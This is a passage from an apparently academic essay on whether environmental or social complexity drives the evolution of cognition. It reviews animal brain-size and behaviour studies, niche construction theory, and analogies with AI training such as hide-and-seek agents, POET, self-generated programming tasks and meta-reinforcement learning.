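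DeCasien became interested in the question because two earlier studies contradicted each other. One found the largest brains in monogamous species, and the other found them in species where several males and several females mate. Both were presented as support for the social hypothesis. The hypothesis does not specify which mating system is the most complex, so it can fit either result, which makes it hard to test.

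The result for fruit also has more than one possible explanation. Finding fruit may require better memory, as the ecological hypothesis implies, or fruit may make a large brain easier to maintain because it provides more energy than leaves.

Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) objected in *Both Diet and Sociality Affect Primate Brain-Size Evolution* that the usual statistical method assumes species adapt instantly. A species that recently switched to leaves may still have a brain suited to its ancestors' diet. Their method estimates how quickly brain size adapts and accounts for each species' probable history.

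In the study's best model, which covered 128 species, diet, mating system and group size explained about a third of the variation in brain size that body size did not explain. For species in which several males and females mate with one another, the model predicted that eating mainly leaves would almost halve brain size over the 73 million years of primate evolution it covered, although this estimate was very uncertain. Among species that did not eat mainly leaves, it predicted brains about three times as large with this mating system as with one in which a male mates with several females that live apart. Doubling group size reduced predicted brain size by 2.7%, an effect that seemed to come entirely from lemurs and their close relatives.

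Grabowski and colleagues concluded that leaf-eating had probably made brains smaller, perhaps because leaves take so much energy to digest. If so, the difference in brain size between fruit-eaters and leaf-eaters is weaker evidence of how hard it is to find fruit.

Results also vary between groups of animals. *Why big brains?* links brain size to both diet and social life in primates, but only to ecology in carnivores. *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds* supports both the social and ecological hypotheses. *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, published in 2026, supports only the ecological hypothesis for octopuses and their relatives.

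Social and ecological complexity may be hard to separate. Shultz and Dunbar (2022) looked for patterns across many primate traits in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, and found that most of the social and ecological variables fell into a single component. If species with complex social lives also tend to have complex ecologies, a small change in the data or method could determine which of the two appears to matter.

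Another 2026 study, *Evolutionary lags in the primate brain size/body size relationship revisited*, examined the order in which primate brains and bodies grew. Bodies seem to have grown first, and in monkeys and apes the brain then grew larger than body size would predict. The paper presents this as support for the social hypothesis, partly because the brain regions that changed most are associated with social cognition. The timing alone does not show what the extra brain tissue was for.

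### Testing behaviour directly

In *The Evolution of Self-Control*, MacLean, Hare and colleagues tested animals' behaviour directly instead of relying only on brain size. They gave one or both of two tasks to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds. In one task, an animal found food in the same container three times, then watched the experimenter move the food to another container. To succeed, it had to search the new container first. In the other task, the animal learned to take food from the open end of an opaque cylinder. The cylinder was then replaced with a transparent one, and the animal had to go around to the end instead of reaching straight for the visible food.

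The table shows how well different traits predicted performance among the 23 primate species.

| Trait | Relationship with performance |
|---|---|
| Brain volume | Explained 55–68% of the variation between species |
| Brain volume relative to body size | Explained 18–30% |
| Number of kinds of food eaten | Strong |
| Percentage of fruit in the diet | Not significant |
| Group size | Not significant |

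Together, brain volume and the number of kinds of food a species eats explained 80% of the variation in primates' combined scores. Judging by the statistics MacLean and colleagues report, this analysis covered only about 14 species, so the percentage may be imprecise.

Variety of diet predicted performance in MacLean and colleagues' study, whereas a different ecological measure mattered in DeCasien and colleagues' study. Variety of diet is closer than that measure to Godfrey-Smith's idea of complexity, because an animal that eats many kinds of food has more states of the world to deal with. It also resembles the number of stimuli in Dridi and Lehmann's model of learning. But flexibility could instead be the cause of a varied diet, since flexible animals may be better at discovering new foods. MacLean and colleagues also considered whether a varied diet merely provides the energy for a large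 brain. That cannot be the whole explanation, because variety of diet still predicted performance when they took brain volume into account.

Later work on other species does not always fit the links between self-control and brain size or diet. *Inhibitory control tests in non-human animals*, a 2025 review, describes pheasants that did poorly on similar tasks but ate a wider range of foods. *High level of self-control ability in a small passerine bird* (Isaksson, Urhan and Brodin, 2018) reports that great tits succeeded in 80% of cylinder trials, almost as often as crows and apes, though their brains are 0.1% the size of a chimpanzee's. In the original study, Asian elephants had the largest brains but got the lowest score on the task with two containers.

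### Seasons and other changes

Neither diet nor group size measures how much an environment changes. The review *Cognitive ecology* (Mettke-Hofmann, 2014) concludes that variable environments generally favour exploration, learning and innovation. For example, Darwin's finches that rely on seasonal food relearned a colour task faster than finches whose food is available all year. Fish from rivers learned a route faster than fish from ponds, where conditions are more stable.

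In lemurs and some monkeys, however, brains tend to be smaller where food is more seasonal, perhaps because large brains are hard to maintain through the lean months. Animals can also deal with seasons by migrating, hibernating or storing food. This fits the claim that environmental complexity is necessary for cognition but not sufficient.

### Magpies in large and small groups

Comparing individuals within one species avoids many of the differences that complicate comparisons between species. Ashton, Ridley and colleagues (2018), in *Cognitive performance is linked to group size and affects fitness*, tested 56 wild Australian magpies from 14 groups of 3 to 12 birds. The birds had to reach around a transparent cylinder, learn which of two colours marked food, adjust when the colours switched, and remember where food was hidden. Group size was the strongest predictor of performance on all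 four tasks.

Birds that did well on one task tended to do well on the others. Among young magpies, group size made no difference 100 days after they left the nest, but those in larger groups did better at 200 and 300 days. These later results come from only 15 birds at 200 days and 10 at 300. The 56 adults came from 14 groups, so they provide only 14 independent group sizes.

Ashton and colleagues found no sign that birds in larger groups did better on the tasks because they had more food or were less wary of them. They could not rule out every other difference between the groups, and changing group sizes in the wild would be very difficult. Among 22 females, the better performers also raised more young, whatever the size of their group.

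Better performance could therefore be useful to magpies, but selection can improve a trait only if offspring partly inherit it. The University of Western Australia's *Social smarts trump genetics when it comes to cluey magpies* (2024) reports that a mother's ability did not guarantee her offspring's, while young birds raised in larger groups learned better. This suggests that social life affects how magpies develop, but it is weaker evidence that social life caused their abilities to evolve.

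Group size may also be too crude a measure. In a study described by Scimex's *Aggressive, bullying magpies aren't as smart as their victims*, a magpie's interactions predicted its learning better than its group size did. Birds that were often targets of aggression performed better, possibly because they could not monopolise food and had to find other solutions. A social problem may thus affect learning by making an ecological problem harder. In *Meta-analyses reveal support for the Social Intelligence Hypothesis*, Speechley, Ashton and colleagues found overall support for the social hypothesis across many species.

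### The growth of the human brain

Humans evolved only once, so researchers cannot compare many independent cases. González-Forero and Gardner (2018), in *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, built a mathematical model instead. In the model, the brain uses energy but also produces skills, which an individual needs to obtain more energy. The individual may face four kinds of challenge:

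- ecological, such as finding food alone
- cooperative, such as finding food with a partner
- competition between individuals, such as outsmarting a rival
- competition between groups, such as two partners outsmarting two others

The researchers looked for the mixture of challenges that would produce adults with human-sized brains and bodies. The best match was 60% ecological, 30% cooperative and 10% competition between groups, with no role for competition between individuals. Cooperation tended to favour smaller brains because individuals could rely on their partners' skills.

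These percentages are the values that work best if the model's assumptions are correct, not measurements of how our ancestors lived. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that rivalry within groups drove the growth of the human brain.

González-Forero later modelled how brain size changed over time in seven human ancestors and relatives. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, the brain expands when ecological challenges become more common and further learning remains substantially beneficial. Knowledge accumulated by earlier generations might provide those benefits. Since such knowledge spreads through social life, a model in which ecological challenges drive brain expansion may still need a social explanation for why a larger brain was beneficial. In *Why did the human brain size evolve?*, González-Forero and Gómez-Robles (2025) recommend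 testing each hypothesis by comparing its predictions about growth and evolution with data. This requires equally detailed models of the rival hypotheses.

The pace of human reproduction is another argument that changing environments played a role in the evolution of flexible behaviour. Biologists usually expect variable environments to favour animals that breed quickly, but human ancestors seem to have bred more slowly as their environments became more variable and their brains tripled in size. The environmental complexity thesis offers the explanation that a slow-breeding animal can cope by changing its behaviour, for example by making new tools. This would explain how our ancestors survived, but it doesn't show that changing environments caused their brains to grow. *Collective action and the collaborative brain* argues that climate had only a weak influence, because skull capacity is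 much more closely associated with population density than with variation in climate.

### What brain size shows

Most of these studies assume that a larger brain indicates more cognition, but the relationship is uncertain. The measurements can also be unreliable. Hooper, Brett and Thornton (2022), in *Problems with using comparative analyses of avian brain size to test hypotheses*, compared published brain sizes for more than 1,000 bird species. The range of figures for one parakeet species included the figures for 159 other species. One dataset gave a fairywren's body weight as 0.98 grams, apparently a misprint for 9.8.

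Hooper and colleagues analysed crows and related birds using several reasonable methods. With one measure of environmental variation, birds that stayed in one place had larger brains than nomadic ones, and environmental variation made no significant difference. With another measure, environmental variation had a significant effect and movement did not. That effect was no longer significant when the researchers classified species in which only some populations migrate differently.

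The estimated effects changed much less than the conclusions did. With only 46 to 59 species, a small shift was enough to move a result across the threshold for statistical significance. Studies this small are therefore a poor basis for concluding that one factor matters and another does not.

Hooper and colleagues also question whether the social and ecological hypotheses should be treated as rivals. In both, animals benefit from gathering information because something important to them is uncertain. Hooper and colleagues recommend measuring that uncertainty directly and testing how animals perform when it changes, which is similar to Desmond's advice to specify the pattern of variation.

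### From behaviour to mechanism

Testing behaviour avoids the problems with brain size, but similar behaviour can come from different mechanisms. In the cylinder task, for example, MacLean and colleagues let animals practise with an opaque cylinder first, so an animal that succeeded with the transparent one may have been repeating a movement it had learned. Ashton and colleagues left out this practice for that reason.

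The cylinder task also doesn't measure everything people mean by self-control. *Ravens, New Caledonian crows and jackdaws parallel great apes in motor self-regulation* distinguishes holding back a movement, as the task requires, from giving up a small reward now for a larger one later. *The comparative science of "self-control"* makes a related criticism and argues that the results of MacLean and colleagues do not show how self-control evolved.

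Seth explains the general problem by separating what an observer sees an animal do in its environment from the mechanism inside the animal that helps produce this behaviour. Besides Simon's ant, he gives an example from the biologist Konrad Lorenz, who grouped a mother duck's responses to her ducklings together as parenting, then found that quite different stimuli triggered each one. The duck did not need a single mechanism for parenting, because the responses had only their target, the duckling, in common.

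The same uncertainty affects more sophisticated behaviour. Chimpanzees are good at predicting each other's behaviour. They might understand what others believe and want, or they might have learned what usually follows certain visible cues. Mikhalevich and colleagues note that researchers often prefer the second explanation because it seems simpler, following a rule that the psychologist C. Lloyd Morgan stated in 1894.

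They reject this preference. An explanation can be simple to state even if the mechanism it describes is complicated. Some argue that evolution favours simpler mechanisms because they use less energy, but this argument holds only if the simpler mechanism does the same job. Mechanisms that produce identical behaviour in one experiment may produce very different behaviour over an animal's life.

Mikhalevich and colleagues propose using evidence from evolution to choose between such explanations. If several distantly related lineages have faced similar environments and evolved similar behaviour and mechanisms, another lineage with the same kind of environment and behaviour probably has the mechanism too. This is a stronger argument than inferring a mechanism from a complex environment alone. However, researchers must already know the mechanism in some lineages by other means. They also cannot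 infer an animal's mechanism from its environment and then count that animal as evidence that such environments produce such mechanisms.

### Hide-and-seek

With artificial agents, researchers can control both the physical environment and the competition. In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues at OpenAI (2020) trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents could move objects and lock them in place, and the hiders had time to prepare before the seekers could move. The hiders earned reward when no seeker could see any of them, and the seekers earned reward when they could see at least one hider. Neither team earned reward for using objects.

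Each team's new strategy created a new problem for the other, as the table shows.

| Games played (approximate) | What the agents learned |
|---|---|
| Early in training | Seekers chased hiders, who ran away |
| 25 million | Hiders built shelters from boxes |
| 100 million | Seekers used ramps to climb over the walls |
| 110 million | Hiders moved the ramps out of the way and locked them |
| 380 million | Seekers climbed onto boxes from the locked ramps and rode them to the shelters |
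| Later | Hiders locked all the boxes and ramps before building shelters |

The researchers had not expected the seekers to ride boxes. The seekers could do this because an agent could push itself along even when standing on something.

This resembles what Sterelny's account would predict for a hostile environment, because the opponents became more demanding while the objects and laws of the simulated world stayed the same. But the agents needed physical variety as well as opponents. The researchers normally varied the layout of each game at random, and when they reduced this variation, fewer of the strategies appeared. The experiment therefore does not support a purely social hypothesis.

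Here too, behaviour that looks like planning may have another mechanism. The agents had hundreds of millions of games in which to learn that building a shelter before the seekers arrived led to reward. To test whether their skills were more general, Baker and colleagues retrained them on five new tasks involving memory and the use of objects. On three of the five, they did modestly better than both agents without this experience and agents trained to seek out novelty. The researchers suspected that the agents had learned skills in a form that was hard to separate and reuse.

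Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later reproduced one of the main strategies, the use of ramps, with far less training. In *Variational Automatic Curriculum Learning for Sparse-Reward Cooperative Multi-Agent Problems*, they trained agents on a single desktop computer, starting with easy tasks and gradually making them harder. Agents can therefore learn to use ramps from a suitable series of tasks as well as from an escalating contest.

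Competition can also leave gaps in what agents learn, as it did with KataGo. The hide-and-seek agents learned to deal with the opponents they met in training, which doesn't mean they could deal with any opponent.

Shacklett and colleagues (2023), in *An Extensible, Data-Oriented Architecture for High-Performance, Many-World Simulation*, rebuilt the hide-and-seek world to run at more than 1.9 million steps per second on one graphics processor. At that speed, researchers would need little computing time to vary the number of companions and rivals while keeping everything else the same, which is very difficult to do with wild magpies.

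## Organisms that change their environments, and causes inside the body

The hide-and-seek agents faced harder problems as training went on because they kept changing each other's surroundings. Animals do the same, which makes it harder to explain their behaviour by their environment. Godfrey-Smith calls an explanation externalist if it explains an organism's features by its environment, and internalist if it explains them by the organism's other features. Bedau (1996), in *The Extent to which Organisms Construct their Environments*, points out that the difference is one of degree, because most explanations mention both. The environmental complexity thesis leans toward externalism. Some critics object that organisms partly make their own environments, and others object that the first nervous systems evolved to solve a problem inside the body.

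### Problems that organisms make for themselves

Levins and Lewontin (1983), in *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution*, argue that organisms create many of the problems they face, whereas biologists often describe adaptation as the solving of problems that already exist in the environment. Some thrushes break snail shells on stones, so stones are part of their environment, while a woodpecker living in the same place has no use for the stones but depends on the bark of the trees. Breaking shells became a problem for thrushes only because they evolved to eat snails.

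Levins and Lewontin describe several ways in which organisms shape their environments:

- They determine which parts of the world are relevant to them, as the thrush and the woodpecker do.
- They alter the world physically. White pines in New England cast such dense shade that their own seedlings cannot grow beneath them, and hardwoods take their place.
- They convert outside signals into different internal ones. For ants that forage only in the shade, a long spell of sunshine eventually registers as hunger.
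- They change the pattern of variation that reaches them. Fat stores smooth out changes in the food supply, while some birds respond to a small change in one food by searching for another.

The last of these is the most relevant to the thesis. If complexity means variety in the states that matter to an organism, an animal with large fat reserves has a simpler environment than a lean animal in the same forest. We therefore cannot measure the forest's complexity first and then ask how each animal responds to it.

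Levins and Lewontin express the disagreement in two pairs of equations. Let O stand for the organism and E for its environment. On the view they reject, the organism changes in response to both, but the environment follows its own laws:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(E)

On their view, the organism also helps to change the environment:

dO/dt = f(O, E) and dE/dt = g(O, E)

They illustrate this with the sea lion, whose ancestors lived on land. At first, water was only a marginal habitat for them. Each small adaptation to swimming made water a larger part of their lives, which increased selection for further adaptations.

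An invented case shows why the second pair matters. Suppose O is the organism's complexity, E is its environment's, and O moves toward E, so dO/dt = E − O. Let dE/dt = c + bO − E, where c is the contribution of outside causes and b is how strongly the organism's complexity adds to the environment's. If b is less than 1, both quantities settle at c/(1 − b), which is c when b is 0 and 2c when b is 0.5. If b is 1 or more, they never settle. Whenever they do settle, they are equal, so a biologist who compared only the final values could not tell how much of the environment's complexity came from the organism. Comparisons of brain size with social life have this problem, since animals with larger brains may also create more complicated societies.

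Feedback can also work in the opposite direction. *On Reciprocal Causation in the Evolutionary Process* describes *Anolis* lizards that move to warmer places when it is cold. This behaviour protects them from the cold and so weakens selection for bodies that tolerate it. In the invented case, b would be negative.

John Odling-Smee and others developed Lewontin's equations into a formal theory of niche construction, as *Diversity and its causes* recounts. Niche construction occurs when organisms change their environment and thereby change the selection pressures on themselves and their descendants. *An introduction to niche construction theory* presents it as a fundamental evolutionary process in its own right. That status is controversial, so Scott-Phillips, Laland and colleagues (2014) brought together one prominent advocate and a team of sceptics to assess it in *The Niche Construction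 Perspective*.

*A generalised approach to the study and understanding of adaptive evolution* concludes that both sides were partly right. When biologists study natural selection, niche construction only supplies variation for selection to act on. It counts as a separate process when organisms build in response to their circumstances and pass on what they have built other than through their genes, as beavers might leave a pond to their young. Strong feedback is a problem for the thesis however biologists classify niche construction.

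### Changing the world and changing what matters

Levins and Lewontin conclude that organisms construct every aspect of their environment. Godfrey-Smith thinks this conflates changing the environment with changing which parts of it matter to the organism. A beaver that builds a dam changes the river. When a thrush starts to eat snails, the stones it can break their shells on begin to matter to it, but the stones stay the same. He reserves "construction" for cases like the dam, and says that "relevance" is a good enough word for the rest.

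In his answer, as Seth reports it, he concedes to internalism that an organism helps to determine which patterns in its environment are relevant, but he bets that those patterns will then explain other features of the organism. For example, given that a thrush eats snails, the way stones are scattered through a wood might explain how well the thrush remembers places. An internalist would bet that little remains to be explained once the organism has determined what is relevant. Neither bet is a general truth about evolution, and biologists would have to settle them case by case.

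In his interview with Marshall, Godfrey-Smith compared his early work with a book by the philosopher Evan Thompson, who holds that an organism itself imposes the form of the external factors that affect it. Godfrey-Smith rejects this view and sees it as the opposite mistake to the one he made in 1996.

Bedau accepts the distinction between changing the world and changing oneself, but argues that changing oneself usually leads to changing the world. He describes a simulated grid in which food never moves and grows back as soon as an agent eats it. The agents can only move and eat, and they cannot sense one another. They still change their own environment by moving, because only one agent can occupy a square. An agent that moves onto a square with food forces its neighbours to go elsewhere, and their movements then determine which squares are free for the first agent.

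Bedau objects that Godfrey-Smith's models leave out such interactions. Godfrey-Smith's model of flexible behaviour treats the environment as fixed and has each organism face it alone. The objection also applies to the payoff models of fleeing and staying. However, the grid shows only that feedback is possible, not that it is large. Ten agents on a million squares would rarely get in each other's way, so treating the environment as fixed would be a good approximation.

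Bedau also notes that the same process can look externalist or internalist depending on the scale at which we view it. In hide-and-seek, the seekers' behaviour, which was external to the hiders, can explain why the hiders locked the ramps. But if we treat both teams as one system, its growing sophistication came largely from within.

Seth thinks Godfrey-Smith gives relevance too small a role. He uses the biologist Jakob von Uexküll's term *Umwelt* for the features of the world that an organism can detect and potentially respond to. To connect an animal's surroundings to the mechanism that controls the animal, we need to know how those surroundings become an *Umwelt*. He therefore proposes a version of the thesis in which complex behaviour, complex mechanisms or both can be understood as ways to respond well to a variable environment, and the *Umwelt* itself can be one of those responses.

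Experiments with robots show how this could work. Harvey, Husbands and Cliff let robots' sensors evolve along with their control systems. The robots had the seemingly difficult task of telling triangles from squares, and they evolved sensors that made it trivial. The thesis can explain these sensors because they evolved. If the designers had fixed them in advance, we would have had to take them as given to apply the thesis, and it could have explained only what evolved around them. In an earlier experiment by Seth, robots with reliable sensors evolved to find their way home using a single sense, while those with noisy sensors combined several.

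Seth admits that there may be no way to decide in advance which parts of a living animal set up its *Umwelt* and which respond to it. An eye movement, for instance, does both. His version is therefore easier to test on artificial agents, whose designers know what they fixed and what they left to evolve.

### The body that had to come first

Turner and colleagues' model of the jellyfish *Aglantha* gives the animal two actions, fleeing and staying. To flee, a jellyfish has to contract its whole bell at once, and the model assumes it can already do this. Keijzer and Arnellos (2017) argue in *The animal sensorimotor organization* that this ability evolved first, and that environmental complexity contributed little to its evolution. Their argument has five steps.

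1. **Large-scale surroundings are not available to every organism.** A single cell responds to chemicals and contacts at its own scale. To register the shape of a large object, an animal needs many cells whose positions relative to one another are significant, as in an eye that forms images. Evolution does not supply such bodies automatically. Multicellular life arose independently at least 13 times, but only animals developed anything like their free-moving way of life.
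2. **Muscle needs coordination.** To squirt water from a balloon-shaped body, an animal must contract much of its surface while controlling the opening. Keijzer and Arnellos infer that early nervous systems spread and timed these contractions.
3. **A coordinated body can sense.** When connected cells contract, tension spreads through the body and affects the cells in turn. Contact with an object disturbs the pattern. The animal can then detect something as large as itself by the way it alters the animal's own movements.
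4. **The materials already existed.** Epithelia, the sheets of connected cells that cover the body and line its cavities, contract and fold to shape an embryo, and their cells respond to tension. Evolution had to make an existing process faster and reversible.
5. **The benefit did not require a complex environment.** Such a body would have helped an animal to position itself over large pieces of food and digest them in a gut. If food was plentiful and easy to find, the surroundings could have been almost uniform.

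Keijzer (2015) calls the scenario behind the second and third steps the "skin brain thesis" in *Moving and sensing without input and output*. Keijzer and Arnellos support the argument by comparing sponges, which have no nerves or true muscle, with jellyfish, which have both.

| Condition | Sponges | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|
| Inside of the body clearly separate from the outside | Doubtful, since water flows through | Yes |
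| Epithelia that contract | Yes | Yes, with muscle |
| Standard body shape | No | Yes |
| Cells sensitive to tension | Probably | Assumed |
| Reversible changes of shape | Yes, but slow | Yes |

A signal can take half an hour to an hour to cross a sponge. Keijzer and Arnellos call sponges a near miss because they mainly lack speed, integration and specific responses. But living sponges may not resemble the ancestors of jellyfish, so the comparison cannot show the order in which these features evolved.

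The second step has the best evidence. *An option space for early neural evolution* (Jékely, Keijzer and Godfrey-Smith, 2015) reports that every animal with a nervous system has muscle, and that the only animals with muscle but no nerves are a group of parasites with very reduced bodies. The third step is more speculative. *Modeling spontaneous activity across an excitable epithelium* examines some of the scenario's assumptions with a computer model, but such a model can show only that early animals could have worked this way.

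The fifth step is the most open to objection. Even where food is plentiful, an animal is only sometimes on top of a piece, and it should behave differently when it is than when it isn't. This is environmental complexity in Godfrey-Smith's sense, though only a little. Keijzer and Arnellos acknowledge that a defender of the thesis could treat feeding on large items as the environmental challenge that led to the new bodies, but they say the defender would have to show where the complexity lies.

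Whether the thesis is true also depends on how "cognition" is defined. Keijzer and Arnellos think that coordinating a body in this way meets a minimal definition. If they are right, and if this coordination evolved in nearly uniform surroundings, environmental complexity is not necessary for cognition and the thesis is false as stated. If cognition instead requires an animal to use information about its surroundings, the thesis can still hold, but it does not explain how the animal came to have a body that could use that information.

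### Coordinating actions with the world and with each other

Godfrey-Smith worked with one of these critics to combine the two views. Jékely and colleagues distinguish two kinds of coordination. Input–output control fits an animal's actions to the state of its environment, as when a jellyfish flees from a touch. Internal coordination fits the actions of the animal's parts to one another, as when the jellyfish's bell contracts as a unit.

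The balance between internal coordination and input–output control depends on how an animal moves. Many small animals swim by beating cilia, tiny hairs that fall into rhythm by themselves because each one moves the water around its neighbours. Some sponge larvae can steer by light without nerves, using cilia as rudders. When nerves control cilia, they mainly add input–output control by speeding the cilia up, slowing them down or stopping them. Muscle has no such automatic rhythm, so nerves have to provide internal coordination before an animal can use its muscles to respond.

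Jékely and colleagues add that nervous systems also control growth and bodily processes such as digestion, and that this role may have been important from the start. *Is Empiricism Empirically False?* surveys other proposals, including Leonid Moroz's suggestion that nervous systems evolved more than once, from secretory cells. The history is too uncertain to decide which kind of coordination came first in every lineage.

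Spurrett amends the thesis to cover both. In his version, cognition enables an agent to coordinate its own capacities, which may be complex, and can also coordinate them with a complex environment. He considers the amendment friendly because cognition still deals with complexity, though some of it is in the agent. However, the amendment makes the thesis harder to refute, because almost any origin of nervous systems would fit if complexity inside the body also counts. As with Desmond's objection to "heterogeneity", the explanation is informative only if it specifies which complexity was involved.

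Burnston and Tramacere (2023), in *Distributed loci of control*, offer a test for dividing credit between internal and external causes. They contrast a radio's power switch with its tuning dial. Both affect the sound, but only the dial determines in detail what we hear. Control is distributed when factors inside and outside a system both act like dials and make different contributions. In their example, people learned to search for a shape among others arranged around a large cube. The cube was irrelevant to the task, but people used it to guide their search and did worse when the researchers removed it, even if the shapes stayed in place. What they had learned depended on the display, and it kept affecting their search after the display changed.

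### Systems that make their own training tasks

A network that learns from a fixed set of examples fits the first pair of equations, because nothing it learns can alter the examples. In reinforcement learning, a network's policy affects which situations it encounters, and so what it learns next. An agent that never opens a door gets no training on the room behind it. This resembles the thrush more than the beaver, since the room exists whether or not the agent enters it. Seth cites work by Nolfi and Parisi on artificial systems that learned to expose themselves only to stimuli they could deal with.

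Some systems go further and create new tasks. An early example is POET, the Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer, which Rui Wang, Joel Lehman and colleagues introduced in 2019. It trained simulated two-legged walkers on obstacle courses, pairing each course with its own walker. Periodically, it made altered copies of the courses, with wider gaps, taller stumps or rougher ground. It kept a new course only if it was neither too easy nor too hard for the current walkers, and preferred courses unlike those it already had. The walkers' abilities therefore helped determine which environments came next.

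POET also tested walkers on one another's courses. One walker on flat ground had learned to shuffle along on one knee. A copy was moved to a course with stumps, where it had to learn to stand up. When it returned to flat ground, it did better than the original. POET produced walkers that could complete some very difficult courses. The researchers could not solve these courses by training on them directly, or by making a course steadily harder until it matched the target. The range of environments was still narrow, because every course was a variation on a few kinds of obstacle that the researchers had chosen.

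In *Absolute Zero* (2025), Andrew Zhao and colleagues trained a single language model to propose programming problems and solve them. The model had to predict a program's output, find an input that would produce a given output, or write a program that fit some examples. It received no reward for proposing a problem that it always solved or never solved. For other proposals, the reward was 1 minus the model's success rate, so a problem it solved one time in eight gave a reward of 0.875. This favours problems that are hard for the model but not beyond its ability, much as POET's rule did.

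In *Absolute Zero*, the model chose the problems, but a computer ran the programs and checked the answers, and the model could not change what a program did. Dewey's requirement of stable links applies here too, and the computer provided them. *R-Zero* (2025), by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, removed this outside check. One copy of a model wrote mathematics problems and another solved them, taking its own most common answer as correct. The models improved, but as the problems became harder, the share of these answers that were correct fell from 79% to 63% over three rounds. A system that supplies both the problems and the answers can thus train itself on its mistakes.

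### What the network brings

The internalist argument has a counterpart in training, because a network can learn from variety only if its design lets it register the differences that matter. Suppose an agent sees a red or green light at the start of a corridor, each half the time, and at the far end must turn left if the light was red and right if it was green. If the light is out of sight by then and the network has no memory, the agent will choose correctly half the time, whether it trains in one corridor or a million. Like the radio's power switch, memory has to be there before variety in the corridors can make a difference.

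Other features of a network act more like the dial. A convolutional network, for instance, would not have learned to sort the stars and moons by location. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced CoinRun, also found that deeper convolutional networks did better on new levels. So what an agent learned depended on its network as well as on the number of levels it trained on.

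Network size and memory matter in richer environments too. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), a team at DeepMind trained agents to adapt to unfamiliar tasks within a few attempts. The agents adapted better with larger networks, longer memories and more varied training tasks.

The models in *Absolute Zero* show a similar pattern. Training on problems they made themselves raised the average test score by 5.7 points for a model with 3 billion weights, 10.2 points for one with 7 billion and 13.2 points for one with 14 billion. The larger models may have set themselves better problems, learned more from each one, or both. They had also learned more from human text beforehand, so part of what looks like an internal advantage may have come from that earlier environment.

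## Training agents on many different tasks

A developer can give a network the memory and size to learn from varied tasks, but it is a further question whether the variety will lead to agency. The reason to expect it is an analogy with evolution:

1. Environments that vary in ways that matter select for flexible control of behaviour.
2. Training selects among policies as evolution selects among organisms.
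3. Training in varied environments therefore produces agents that control their behaviour flexibly in pursuit of goals.

In training, as in nature, variation favours flexible behaviour only if it changes which action is best and reliable cues indicate what to do. Giving every maze a different wall colour adds variety, but an agent can ignore the colours and do just as well.

The timing of the variation also matters. *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior* (Nisioti and Moulin-Frier, 2020) draws on research into human evolution to suggest that natural selection favours learning when the environment differs noticeably between generations but changes slowly within a lifetime. Developers can imitate this pattern by keeping the rules of a task fixed for a while and then replacing them.

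### Where training differs from evolution

Animals need energy to run a flexible control system, so evolution may not favour one even if it improves their decisions. A standard neural network uses the same amount of computation whether its policy is simple or flexible, so in this respect training should produce flexible control more readily than evolution does. Language models that write out their reasoning are a partial exception, because longer reasoning takes more computation.

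Mistakes are also less dangerous for most trained agents than for animals. Uchiyama (2026), in *From Theory of Mind to Theory of Environment*, points out that evolutionary success multiplies over time, whereas reinforcement learning usually adds up rewards. Suppose a cautious lineage grows by 10% every year, while a bold one grows by 50% a year for nine years and then dies out in the tenth. The bold lineage has the higher average growth factor, 1.35 compared with 1.1, so a method that added up yearly scores would rank it higher. But after ten years, the cautious lineage has grown to about 2.6 times its original size and the bold one is extinct.

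Uchiyama concludes that adding up rewards underestimates the danger of exploring. This might help explain why standard agents took more risks than mice when both had to avoid a robot. It also means training may produce exploration more easily than evolution does, since an agent can fail thousands of times and start again.

Animals have to work to stay alive because their bodies decay. In *Requirements for Open-Ended Evolution in Natural and Artificial Systems*, Taylor (2015) notes that digital organisms usually don't. In Tierra and Avida, two simulations of evolving computer programs, the system prevents programs from overwriting one another. This protection makes prolonged evolution possible but limits how the programs can interact. Taylor thinks a lack of rich interactions is partly why such simulations soon stop producing anything new.

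The goals also come from a different source. Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, whereas in reinforcement learning a developer decides what earns reward, and can reward behaviour that would be useless to any animal. The analogy therefore supports the narrower conclusion that varied training may produce agents that flexibly pursue the kinds of goals their training rewarded.

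### How an agent adapts with fixed weights

An agent whose weights no longer change can still improve at a new task if it has a memory. This is in-context adaptation. Developers can train agents to do it through meta-reinforcement learning, which works as follows:

1. The developer picks a task at random. Its rules, some of them hidden, stay the same for an episode of several trials.
2. At each step, the network receives what the agent observes, together with its last action and reward.
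3. The environment resets after each trial, but the agent's memory does not.
4. Training adjusts the weights to increase the reward over the whole episode. The developer then clears the memory and picks another task.
5. After many tasks, the developer fixes the weights and gives the agent a task it has never seen.

The hidden rules differ between tasks, so storing the answer to one task in the weights is of little use in the next, but weights that make the agent find out and remember each task's answer are useful in all of them.

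The same process can teach an agent to explore, even if nobody rewards exploration. Suppose that a safe lever always gives a reward of 0.6, while another lever gives 1 on every pull in half of all episodes and nothing in the rest. If an episode has one trial, the agent should pull the safe lever, since the other gives only 0.5 on average. If an episode has five trials, always pulling the safe lever earns 3. An agent that tries the uncertain lever first earns 5 if that lever gives rewards, and can otherwise switch to the safe lever and earn 2.4. This averages 3.7, so training favours trying the uncertain lever and remembering the result. An agent without memory could not average more than 3.

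Nisioti and Moulin-Frier compare adjusting an agent's weights to evolution, and the agent's learning within each task to an animal's development. This makes the analogy more exact, because evolution gave animals the ability to learn, among other things, and an agent with memory can acquire something similar from training.

Agents that adapt quickly to new tasks need much more training beforehand. *XLand-MiniGrid* (2023) explains that they need thousands of different tasks to generalise.

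### From mazes to XLand

Yan Duan, John Schulman and colleagues demonstrated this kind of training in *RL²* (2016), and Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind independently developed much the same idea. Duan and colleagues trained networks on problems like the lever problem and on randomly generated mazes. On small problems, the trained networks did nearly as well as algorithms that people had designed for those problems.

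Karl Cobbe and colleagues followed CoinRun with Procgen (2019), a set of sixteen games with program-generated levels, and used it to study how many levels an agent needs to train on. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much worse on new levels than on their training levels. In some games, agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to nearly close this gap. Procgen tested whether a policy worked on a new level straight away, not whether the agent improved with practice.

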